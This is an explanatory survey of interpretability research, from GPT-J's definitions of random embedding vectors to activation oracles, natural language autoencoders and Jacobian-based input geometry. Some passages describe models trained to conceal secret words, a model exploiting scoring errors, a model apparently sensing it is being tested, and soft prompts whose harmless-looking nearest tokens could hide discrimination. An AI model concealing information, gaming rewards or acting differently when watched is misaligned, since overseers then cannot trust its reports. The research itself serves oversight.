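*Mapping the semantic void* (mwatkins, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested random input vectors on GPT-J, an open model with 50,257 tokens in ordinary use and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. mwatkins put each vector between the quotation marks in the prompt "A typical definition of '…' would be" and had the model write a definition, always choosing the most likely next token.

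Nearly all the token embeddings have a length of about 2, so they lie in a thin shell around the origin. Their average, called the centroid, is 1.72 away from the origin. Nearly all the embeddings are about 1 away from the centroid, so they also lie in a thin shell around it. The post originally presented the overlap of the two shells as a special ring-shaped region.

Several commenters pointed out that any cloud of random points looks like this in a space with thousands of dimensions. A squared distance is a sum of thousands of terms, and their random variation mostly averages out. Two random directions are also nearly at right angles, so the other distances follow from Pythagoras' theorem. The centroid is 1.72 from the origin, so a token that is 1 away from the centroid, at right angles to the centroid's direction, is $\sqrt{1.72^2 + 1^2} = 1.99$ from the origin. Two such tokens should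 be $\sqrt{2} = 1.41$ apart, and the measured average is 1.42. mwatkins accepted the point and added a note to the post.

The tokens' distances from the centroid still vary more than they would if all 4,096 coordinates varied independently and equally. In that case, the distances would have a standard deviation of about 0.011, but a later post gives the real figure as 0.082. Some tokens are therefore unusually close to the centroid or far from it, or the embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others.

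mwatkins had GPT-J define 100 random vectors at each of 112 distances from the centroid, from 0.018 to about 22,000. For the centroid, GPT-J gave "a person who is not a member of a group". At a distance of 0.5, most definitions were about people who are members of a group. At a distance of around 1, where the real tokens are, GPT-J also gave definitions about authority, states of being and the ability to do something.

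Further out, the definitions became stranger and more varied. Many described small round things, holes, pointed instruments, pieces of cloth, or flat yellowish-white objects. Others were about royal families, religious orders, or people who don't belong to a particular religion. The definitions varied most at distances of about 5 to 10, well beyond the real tokens. Past 500, nearly every definition was again about a person in a group with a common characteristic.

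mwatkins described this pattern as a crude ontology arranged in layers around the centroid, but offered no explanation and asked readers for suggestions.

### The same themes in other models

A follow-up post, *What’s up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024), repeated the experiment with 15 more base models (models trained only to continue text) from the GPT-2, Pythia, OpenLLaMa, StableLM and Mistral families. The smallest had 70 million parameters. Group membership was the most common theme in the definitions across the models. Eight of the 16 models, counting GPT-J, defined at least one random vector with the same phrase about a person outside the Mormon church, and nine produced "A person who is not a member of the clergy".

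The arrangement by distance varied more between models than the themes did. In most models, as in GPT-J, definitions about groups dominated at large distances. In both GPT-2 models and the three largest Pythia models, the text at large distances became nonsense and stray punctuation.

A model can respond to a few real tokens much as it does to random vectors. These "glitch tokens", such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", hardly occur in the training text, so training probably moved their embeddings very little from their random starting values. GPT-3 defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture".

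The same phrases appear in many models. Whether this is evidence of a shared structure in their embedding spaces depends on how much of each definition, if any, comes from the vector.

### Does the definition come from the vector or the prompt?

*What's up with all the non-Mormons?* includes a control prompt with nothing between the quotation marks, so the model receives only ordinary tokens. 13 of the 16 models responded with a definition about belonging, or not belonging, to a group, rather than one about silence or absence, as one might expect. Pythia-12B gave the phrase about the Mormon church, and the base version of GPT-4 gave the one about the clergy.

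This is strong evidence that models write about these themes when they have to define something they have no information about. The definitions also depend on the prompt's wording. When mwatkins changed it to "According to the dictionary, '…' means", the definitions nearest the centroid were no longer about people. Almost all were "to be" or "to become", which is consistent with the new prompt introducing verbs more naturally. The familiar themes returned at greater distances from the centroid.

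Models also have strong default topics when they are not asked for a definition. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS, given very short inputs with no topic, wrote about programming 27 percent of the time and about mathematics 25 percent of the time. Other model families had their own preferences. A recurring theme is therefore weak evidence about the vector in the prompt. The definitions, however, were often the same across families, perhaps partly because a request for a definition leaves far fewer plausible openings than a prompt with no topic.

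The method of choosing tokens probably exaggerates it further. If "a person" has only a 10 percent probability as the start of a definition but every alternative has less, always taking the most likely token produces "a person" every time. One commenter on the second post pointed out that the long phrase about the Mormon church arises in the same way, because each word is likely given the ones before it. The commenter predicted that choosing tokens according to their probabilities would give a much more representative set of definitions.

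Another commenter suggested that the model gives circular definitions, such as a person in a group of people who are not members of the group, because its attention heads get no useful information from the item between the quotation marks when the definition needs a detail. Simpler patterns, such as repeating an earlier word, would then determine the next word. If so, a logit lens should show the model's prediction settling on the repeated word at an earlier layer than its predictions settle when it defines a real word.

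### What normalisation does to distance

The default definitions explain what GPT-J writes, but not why its output depends on the vector's distance from the centroid. Some readers suspected that the cause was layer normalisation, the rescaling that a model applies to vectors before most of its calculations. This rescaling removes most of the information about a vector's length, so moving away from the centroid matters mainly because it changes the vector's direction.

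A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the centroid, so the angle between the centroid and a vector at distance $r$ from it has a tangent of about $r / 1.72$.

| Distance from centroid | Angle from the centroid's direction | Typical definitions in GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3° | People outside or inside a group |
| 1 | 30° | Group members, authority, states of being |
| 5 | 71° | The most varied |
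| 100 | 89° | Still varied, with many small objects |
| 1,000 | 89.9° | People who share a characteristic |

Close to the centroid, all the random vectors have nearly the same direction, so the model receives nearly the same input each time, which would explain why it gives nearly the same definition. As the angle from the centroid grows, the random part makes up more of the vector and the definitions become more diverse.

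The definitions change between distances of 100 and 1,000 while the angle hardly does, so direction can't be the whole explanation. The model's running sum may explain the change. Normalisation rescales the copy of the vector that goes into each calculation, but the original stays in the sum at its full length. If that length is 1,000, whatever the layers add is tiny in comparison, and the state at that position stays close to the random vector throughout the model. Later positions that attend to it then receive only an unprocessed random direction.

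The empty-quotation control rules out normalisation as the source of the themes, since the same themes appear without unusual vectors. *What’s up with all the non-Mormons?* goes further and argues that the control rules out any central role for normalisation. But the control has no distance to vary, so it can't show why GPT-J gives different definitions at different distances.

### Moving away from a word

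If distance from the centroid determined the kind of definition, it should do so in every direction. *Mapping the semantic void II* tests this by moving the embeddings of ten words that GPT-J can define, such as "broccoli", "London" and "transistor", towards the centroid or directly away from it.

As the vector for "broccoli" moves towards the centroid, the model keeps defining it as a vegetable until about half the original distance. Just past that point, the model defines it as a member of the British royal family, and then as a member of a group. As the vector moves outwards, the model keeps defining it as a vegetable until it is about 145 times as far from the centroid as a normal token. The other words also keep recognisable definitions over long distances, and most switch to group membership between about 125 and 230 times the normal distance.

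At a distance of 100 from the centroid, the model might interpret a random vector as a small round object, but it still interprets a vector in the direction of "broccoli" as a vegetable. This is hard to reconcile with an ontology arranged in shells around the centroid. The meaning depends mainly on direction, and distance matters mainly when it changes the direction or makes the vector too long for the model's layers to process normally.

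The post also tests vectors along straight lines between pairs of words, as Marro and colleagues did with fruit, but the results look quite different. On the way from "radio" to "laundry", GPT-J defines the vector as a broadcast medium or station for the first half of the path. At the next step the definition changes to a place where people buy or sell things, and then to a place for washing clothes. For most pairs, a closer look at the middle of the path showed that the definition changed abruptly.

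The two findings are compatible, because Marro and colleagues recorded probabilities and the blog post recorded only the most likely text. If the probability of a definition's first word falls smoothly from 51 to 49 percent, the written definition can change completely. "Radio" and "laundry" also have much less in common than apples and bananas, so fewer shared properties could survive in the middle.

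The definitions at the border often describe neither word. For instance, GPT-J defines a vector between "purple" and "radio" as a person who is not a member of a particular group. At the midpoint, each word contributes only half of its displacement from the centroid. In the single-word results, that was roughly the point where GPT-J stopped defining "broccoli" as a vegetable, so both contributions may be too small to override the default.

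A few pairs of words do produce blended definitions. For one vector between "Laos" and "trumpet", GPT-J's definition is a trumpet-like instrument used in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia. For one between "purple" and "trumpet", it is a large flower with a trumpet-shaped, usually red or purple, corolla. Neither word alone would lead to these definitions, and they are too specific to be what the prompt produces by default. In these cases, GPT-J seems to have used information from both words in a single vector.

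## Can vectors that match no token be put into words?

GPT-J will define almost any vector placed between quotation marks in a prompt, but much of the definition can come from the rest of the prompt. The simplest alternative is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. This doesn't require running the model, but the result is always a token already in the vocabulary.

### The nearest tokens of a soft prompt

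A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that match no token, trained to make a model perform a task. The vectors go in front of each input, where a written instruction would go, and training changes the vectors but not the model. Soft prompts often work well, so it would be useful to know what written instruction each one is equivalent to.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether the nearest tokens reveal this. They first trained ordinary soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Then they chose a text that had nothing to do with the task and trained a soft prompt of the same length $L$ to minimise

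$$\text{task loss} + \frac{\gamma}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert p_i - e_{t_i} \rVert^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the $i$-th vector of the soft prompt and $e_{t_i}$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token of the chosen text. The second term pulls the vectors towards that text, and $\gamma = 0.01$ sets how strongly. The experiment used 62 texts. 32 were instructions for other tasks, and 30 were random sentences from a large corpus.

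| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, pulled towards an unrelated text | Word overlap of nearest tokens with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News, four topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Questions, six types of answer | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

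One soft prompt sorted news by topic with 89.2 percent accuracy, although its nearest tokens exactly spelled out an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another, with a line of program code as its nearest tokens, graded film reviews about as well as an ordinary soft prompt. Soft prompts whose nearest tokens correctly described the task lost about as much accuracy as those whose nearest tokens were irrelevant to it.

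The effect was stronger in larger models. On the two-way film reviews, the pull towards an unrelated text reduced accuracy by 1.2 percent in the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2 percent in the largest. Very short prompts were the main exception. With four tokens, the overlap with the chosen text stayed below 60 percent.

Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for misleading soft prompts, starting each search at the embeddings of the chosen text. Their results therefore show that the nearest tokens can be completely wrong, but not how often they are wrong when the search isn't steered. They also report that ordinary soft prompts have seemingly irrelevant nearest tokens. In a few of their examples, a stray token hints at the task. The nearest tokens of one prompt for grading film reviews reproduced a sentence about "passive sheep", but those of a slightly more accurate version of the prompt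 had "terrible sheep" instead.

### Why one token covers so many vectors

Khashabi and colleagues define the nearest token as the one whose embedding has the highest dot product with the vector. Every vector has a nearest token, so the tokens divide the whole space into regions, each containing infinitely many vectors.

In the toy model, with bank = (1, 1), river = (0, 2) and money = (2, 0), the dot products of a vector $(a, b)$ with the three tokens are $a + b$, $2b$ and $2a$. Every vector with $b > a$ is therefore translated as "river". Here is what the toy model predicts when three such vectors take the place of "river" in the text "river bank":

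| Vector | Nearest token | State at "bank" | Probability of "river" next |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.1) | river | (2, 2.05) | 35% |
| (0, 2) | river | (1.5, 2.5) | 67% |
| (−10, 12) | river | (−3.5, 7.5) | over 99.9% |

The toy model has one attention step, which only averages, so no vector from the "river" region can make it favour "money". A deep model has no such restriction. Khashabi and colleagues attribute their results to this depth, because the soft prompt passes through every layer and small differences at the input can have large effects later. Soft prompts with the same nearest tokens can also differ in many ways. In GPT-2 Large, a soft prompt of 14 vectors has 17,920 coordinates, and fixing the nearest tokens only limits their range, while the tasks have at most six possible answers.

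Vectors in the same region may still usually behave alike. GPT-J kept defining the vector for "broccoli" as a vegetable even when mwatkins moved it far from the centroid. Moving a vector in a straight line away from the centroid will probably miss the unusual directions that change the model's behaviour, but training can search for them. So the nearest token may be a fair guide to a vector if someone has moved it slightly at random, but a poor guide if an optimiser has adjusted it.

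Khashabi and colleagues warn that a company could sell a soft prompt that discriminates against a minority when ranking job applicants, and reassure its customers by showing them that the prompt's nearest tokens are harmless.

### Models that reason in vectors

Language models usually reason by writing tokens and reading them back, which leaves a text people can inspect. Coconut, a method from 2024, feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input vector instead of a token. *Projected Autoregression* (Naparstek, 2026) describes these "continuous thoughts" as a way to support planning and backtracking.

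A related method, soft thinking, feeds back a mixture of token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model has just computed. In the toy model, "river bank" gives "bank", "river" and "money" probabilities of 24, 67 and 9 percent, so the next input would be

$$0.24\,(1, 1) + 0.67\,(0, 2) + 0.09\,(2, 0) = (0.42,\ 1.58).$$

The nearest token is "river", which leaves out a third of the mixture. In soft thinking, recording the weights avoids this loss because they determine the input exactly. But the weights alone don't show how the model will respond to that input. Marro and colleagues found that a model's prediction for a mixture of two words is not always a blend of its predictions for each.

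Coconut's vectors have no such recipe. Their nearest tokens can be listed, but soft prompts show that such a list can look like sensible reasoning and have little to do with what the vectors do. Training a model only to reach correct answers does not reward misleading nearest tokens, as Khashabi and colleagues' second loss term did, but it does not reward informative ones either.

Naparstek's own model shows one way to provide that incentive. It predicts the next vector instead of the next token, and training rewards it for landing close to the embedding of the correct token and far from those of others. The model keeps its latest vectors (up to 16) in a movable tail and refines them step by step. When a vector reaches the front of the tail, the program finds the nearest token and replaces the vector with that token's exact embedding. This discards everything else in the vector, apart from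 any influence it has already had on the rest of the tail. The nearest tokens are therefore an almost complete record of what the model passes on to itself, whereas Coconut passes on the whole vector.

Rounding seems to reduce the quality of the text only modestly. With rounding, a model with 3 billion parameters produced far less repetitive text than an ordinary version that always took the most likely token. Its text resembled human text less closely than the ordinary version's did when repetition was penalised (0.849 against 0.953 on a standard measure).

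### Asking a model about a hidden state

A verbalizer is a language model that takes a hidden state as input and describes it in ordinary text, so, unlike a lens, it is not limited to single tokens.

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training. It saves a hidden state from a model's run on one text, then runs the model on a second prompt that asks for a description of a placeholder, and replaces the hidden state at the placeholder's position with the saved one. SelfIE works similarly. In the versions that *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compares, Patchscopes inserts the state at one position and SelfIE copies it to five consecutive ones.

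These methods ask a lot of the model, because its early layers have never had to process a state from a later layer. LatentQA therefore trains the verbalizer on hidden states paired with questions and correct answers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a much wider range of training tasks. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to answer any question about that model's hidden states. Its prompt contains one placeholder for each hidden state $v_i$, and after an early layer the state $h_i$ at that placeholder becomes

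$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The rescaling gives $v_i$ the same length as $h_i$, so that states from any layer arrive at a size the oracle can handle.

Researchers know the answers to the training questions from the original text. Some questions are about instructions the model had received, such as what tone to adopt, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text's sentiment or truth. In the largest group, the oracle must predict the words just before or after the place where the hidden states came from. Researchers can produce unlimited such examples from any text. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one high-end processor.

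The main tests used models that concealed information. In one task, twenty versions of Gemma 2 had been trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. Karvonen and colleagues prompted each model for its word, recorded its hidden states as it refused, and asked the oracle one question about them. The oracle produced the correct word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internal states. In a second task, in which Llama 3.3 followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 percent.

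The result on secret words is good evidence that the oracle gets information from the hidden states. The oracle had been trained only on the original Gemma, which had no secret, so it couldn't have learned the word in training. It also had to answer questions about a kind of model it hadn't been trained on. But 21 percent is a low rate for anyone who needs to rely on a single answer.

### Natural language autoencoders

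Activation oracles can be trained only on questions with known answers, but we don't know the answers to the most interesting questions about a hidden state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that doesn't need known answers. It tests a description of a hidden state by trying to rebuild the state from it, which should be possible if the description contains what is in the state.

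A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state $h$ in place of a token's embedding and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, reads the description and produces a vector $R(z)$. Training reduces the reconstruction loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{mean}\, \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

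with all hidden states scaled to length 1. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression. The verbalizer can't, because derivatives don't pass through a choice of words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

This loss doesn't require the description to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on another model's summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state, written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of those summaries. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

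They measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average state and 1 for a perfect one. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, far more than a few token vectors from the Jacobian lens could explain. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the reconstructor is a large network that can fill in much of what a description only implies.

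Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a description is connected to what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model's second line ended in "rabbit", and the description of its hidden state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's hidden state changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

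This might work only because the edited text contains the word "mouse", so a second experiment avoided naming the answer. The model's instructions rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common, while a random vector had less effect. However, the original behaviour was fragile and apparently didn't occur in the public version of the model.

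The descriptions have also led researchers to discoveries they could confirm in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found foreign prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

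### Identifying a vector without explaining it

Many of the statements in these descriptions are false. For a text about Korean history, a description might name a historical source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's theme were right more often than statements about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study on the Alignment Forum, reports that for Opus 4.6, 64 percent of statements about themes were right, compared with 24 percent of statements about details. Training improved the reconstructions but left the rate of false statements about the same.

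A description can be inaccurate and still lead back to the right vector. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) presents nearly the same method, developed independently for the model Qwen3-8B, and reports two results that seem to conflict. Chalnev generated descriptions of 1,000 hidden states and turned each description back into a vector. The closest original was the right one in 95.7 percent of cases. But on each of six yes-or-no classification tasks, the descriptions did worse than linear probes applied to the hidden states themselves.

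A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict one property from a hidden state. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, high accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the state, but doesn't show that the model uses it. Chalnev's comparison therefore shows that the states contained information that the descriptions had lost. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because each was trained for the one question it was tested on, while the verbalizer generated its descriptions without access to the questions.

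Descriptions can pass the retrieval test even if they are incomplete or wrong. Ten independent yes-or-no facts are enough to single out one item among 1,000, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and a description can convey ten such facts while omitting the one that matters. The facts can also be misstated. If a verbalizer always wrote "baking" for texts about chemistry, the reconstructor could learn the association and rebuild the right state from the wrong word. Chalnev also notes that the retrieval test mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good.

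*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that an autoencoder can explain much of the variance in hidden states even when nearly all the statements it produces are implausible. The paper describes two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one that started from normal summaries and one that started from summaries Claude had deliberately made false. At the end of training, the first explained 70 percent of the variance and the second 68 percent, although 99.3 percent of the second's statements were implausible. Even in the first, the share of plausible statements fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during training.

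Part of the explanation is that the false summaries still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly. Another autoencoder, which started from only the final paragraph of each summary, about the last token, explained 67 percent of the variance. So reconstruction may depend mostly on a few correct words at the end, and the rest of the description may vary with little effect on it. These were small models with little training data, and their descriptions were much less accurate than those for Opus 4.6. But the share of variance explained was lower for Opus 4.6, at 61 percent, so good reconstruction is a poor measure of accuracy.

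Training removes some kinds of falsehood. When every initial summary ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the demand disappeared from the descriptions within the first 12 percent of the reinforcement learning. The demand was the same for every hidden state, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the hidden state can help the reconstructor, and when it does, training does not discourage it.

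*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests the difference between identifying a state and describing it truthfully. The test gives an autoencoder's reconstructor two descriptions and checks which one leads to a vector closer to the original state. When the alternative described a different conversation, the correct description led to the closer vector in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the unchanged description did so only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is not clearly better than guessing.

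The second test assumes that the original description is true. If the claim that was changed was already false, both versions are wrong, and there is no reason to expect the original to do better. Many claims in such descriptions are false, so this could explain part of the poor result. The altered versions also shared at least 96 percent of their words with the original, so it is unsurprising that the reconstructions differed only slightly. But that difference is what matters to someone deciding whether a particular claim is true.

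Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that a description with a false account of a state's purpose could get as high a reconstruction score as one with a true account. Suppose one part of a description lists the words a state responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and another part says the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to locate the state. The score then rewards the second part only for moving the reconstructed vector closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

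They contrast this with tests that intervene in the model. In an earlier experiment, a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers replaced its internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the feature had not represented the state, replacing it would probably not have changed the answer in this way.

The "rabbit" experiment is such a test, and Šekrst and Geld accept that it shows a connection between the hidden state and the rhyme. They argue that the evidence comes from changing the model's state and watching its output, and that the reconstruction score adds nothing to it. This seems right, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the method in a similar way. They read the descriptions for recurring themes, treat these themes as hypotheses and look for confirmation elsewhere.

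The descriptions would be most useful when they report something the model never writes, but that is also when they are hardest to confirm. On 10 of 16 standard tests, the descriptions suggested in more than 5 percent of transcripts that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote anything like this. The share fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as it should if the model did think it was being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that it would also fall if the hidden state only reflected how artificial a prompt looks, without any belief about being tested.

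### What the verbalizer already knows

A verbalizer is a capable language model, so it can guess. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently gave false ones when the questions demanded details. Many apparent successes had a simpler explanation, which the paper calls text inversion, in which the oracle recovers some of the nearby text from the hidden state and then answers as any reader of it would. The training data encourage this. According to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a forum post on the same tests, about 600,000 of the million training examples require the oracle to produce words near the hidden state.

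Text inversion still uses the hidden state, but a verbalizer's answer can also come from its own weights. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that descriptions can reflect information stored in the verbalizer. GPT-J's default definitions raised a similar problem.

The verbalizer's own knowledge also complicates one of the best results for natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned, from invented research papers, to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers. They asked an AI agent to find out why the model behaved oddly. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could identify the cause without seeing any of the training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder couldn't do this reliably. But the verbalizer had started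 as a copy of the same model, so its weights also contained the invented research. When it mentioned that research, the information could have come from the hidden state or from its own weights.

Descriptions from autoencoders trained at a later layer often mentioned particular habits that resulted from the scoring errors, but didn't mention the errors as a general phenomenon. This suggests that the hidden state mattered, since the layer should have made less difference if the verbalizer had been drawing only on its own stored knowledge. The distinction may not matter much to an auditor, because either source reveals something about the model, but it matters for the claim that the description translates a particular vector.

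Starting from the model under study can also make an oracle worse at reading it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on versions of Qwen3-8B that were hiding a word, such as "leaf" or "moon". In the clearest case, oracles trained on a model hiding the same word as the model under study named that word only 35 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on models hiding a different word and 94 percent for an oracle trained on the original model.

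Linear probes could still detect the word inside the oracle, which had apparently learned not to report it. A plausible reason is that the word left a trace in nearly every hidden state during training but was almost never the right answer, so ignoring it improved the oracle's score. The effect was weaker for models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret. Even so, if a verbalizer doesn't mention a concept, that is only weak evidence that the hidden state lacks it.

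### Evidence that verbalizers read the vector

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, returned to the analogies that made word2vec famous. They ran four models on single words from the same test set and combined the hidden states as one would combine static embeddings, for example

$$h(\text{Paris}) - h(\text{France}) + h(\text{Germany}).$$

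The result is not the embedding of any token, and probably not the hidden state of any text. The researchers had the verbalizer describe the vector instead of searching a table for the nearest word. The expected word, "Berlin" in this example, appeared in 80 to 87 percent of the descriptions, and the subtracted word almost never appeared.

To test whether the verbalizer was only finding "Germany" in the vector and associating it with "Berlin", Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked at cases where the state for the third word alone never led to the expected word. In those cases, 77 to 82 percent of descriptions of the combined vector still mentioned the expected word. The verbalizer therefore responds to the combination, but it could still be using its own knowledge of geography to get from "Germany" and "capital city" to "Berlin", so the experiment doesn't establish that "Berlin" itself is in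 the vector. The percentages also can't be compared with word2vec's, because a description contains many words, any of which could be the right one.

They also used the autoencoder to describe the difference between the hidden states of each model that had a secret word and those of the original model on the same text. For most of the models, the description included the secret word. The most informative positions came before the user's question, so the secret was readable before the model had written anything. The autoencoder had trained only on the original model, so the word is unlikely to have come from the autoencoder's own knowledge.

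Better training data can reduce some of the other problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes oracles trained on text the model itself had written, with tasks they couldn't solve by recovering nearby words. These oracles were less vague and made things up less often, though the improvements were modest. Denamganaï similarly suggests rewarding autoencoders for descriptions that rule out false alternatives, as well as for rebuilding the hidden state.

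Asking more than once also helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring positions. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate how far to trust an oracle about a secret word. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless, but agreement among twenty separate answers was informative. When the researchers could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better still, though this again limits the answer to a finite list of words.

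## What do a model's derivatives reveal about its inputs?

Researchers usually check a description of a vector by changing the vector and observing how the model's output changes. A derivative gives the result of every sufficiently small change at once, and anyone with the model's weights can compute it at any input vector, even one that doesn't correspond to a token. Derivatives can show which small changes to an input affect the model's output. They are harder to use for comparing texts, because texts differ by whole tokens and replacing a token is not a small change.

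### Measuring an input change by its effect

Write the embeddings of a text one after another as a single long vector $x$, and let $J$ be the Jacobian of the model's output at $x$. A small change $v$ to the input changes the output by about $Jv$, which has length

$$\lVert Jv \rVert = \sqrt{v^\top J^\top J\, v}.$$

The pullback metric, $J^\top J$, measures an input change by its effect on the output, so two changes of the same ordinary length can have very different pullback lengths. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026), which applies the metric to image models, points out that a change has zero pullback length if $J$ maps it to zero. Among changes of the same ordinary length, those along the direction with $J$'s largest singular value have the greatest pullback length. The Fisher metric is also a pullback metric, with predicted probabilities as the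 output.

In the toy model, replace "river" in the text "river bank" with a vector $(a, b)$, and let the output $D$ be the score of "river" minus the score of "bank". ("Money" always scores as far below "bank" as "river" scores above it, so $D$ determines the whole prediction.) Working through the attention step gives

$$D = \frac{b - a}{1 + e^{2 - a - b}}.$$

At the vector for "river", (0, 2), $D$ is 1 and its derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are 0 and 1. Raising $b$ by 0.1 raises the probability of "river" from 66.5 to 69.3 percent. Raising $a$ by 0.1 changes it by less than 0.1 percentage points because two effects cancel. The vector becomes slightly more like "money", which lowers the probability, but "bank" also attends to it more, which raises the probability because the vector is still mostly "river".

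The result depends on what counts as the output. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes choosing a metric in this way as choosing a space of outputs whose distances we already trust. In the toy model, raising $a$ moves the last hidden state but has no first-order effect on the prediction, because it adds equal amounts to both coordinates and so raises all three scores equally.

### Tracing inputs that a model treats alike

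If an input moves continuously, always in a direction of zero length, the output never changes. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (Benfenati and Marta, 2022) calls the set of inputs reachable from a given input in this way an equivalence class, and proves that it is a smooth surface under certain assumptions about the layers. In the toy model, the class of "river" is a curve through (0, 2), (0.82, 2.18) and (1.43, 2.57).

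*Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to transformers on the grounds that their operations are smooth. Smoothness alone doesn't fully justify this, because the number of effective directions can drop at particular inputs. Away from those inputs, the inputs that produce the same output still form a smooth surface locally, which is enough for an algorithm that takes small steps.

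Their algorithm SiMEC traces an equivalence class. At each step it computes $J^\top J$, finds the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, picks one of them at random as $v$, and moves the input to

$$x + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}}\, v,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. A companion algorithm, SiMExp, picks an eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue and takes a step twice as long, in order to leave the class. Both can change some tokens' vectors and leave the others alone.

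Equivalence classes are usually curved, so straight steps drift off them. In the toy model with $D$ as the output, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 1 at "river". One SiMEC step of the default size can lead to (1, 2), where the probability of "river" has fallen from 67 to 58 percent. Shorter steps follow the curve more closely, but it takes more of them to cover the same distance, a trade-off that Benfenati and colleagues acknowledge.

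The algorithms are also slow. Finding the eigenvectors of a matrix with $n$ rows takes time proportional to $n^3$, so doubling the number of tokens multiplies the work by eight. With BERT, 1,000 steps took almost two hours per sentence on average. Much of this computation seems avoidable for a classifier, since its Jacobian has only a few rows. Removing the part of a random vector that lies in the span of those rows leaves a direction of zero effect, without decomposing the large matrix.

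### What happens on the way back to tokens

The vectors that SiMEC and SiMExp produce don't match any token, so Benfenati and colleagues had to turn them back into text. They limited the vectors to the range of the original embeddings, then passed the vectors through a version of BERT trained to fill in missing words. They took the five most likely tokens at each position they had changed and put these into the original sentence.

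They tried this on eight sentences with a BERT model that detects hate speech. As the number of steps grew, the probability of the original class stayed roughly constant for the sentences from SiMEC but fell for those from SiMExp. So the decoded tokens preserve some of the difference between the two kinds of direction. But BERT classified some of SiMEC's sentences differently from the original, so those sentences had left the equivalence class.

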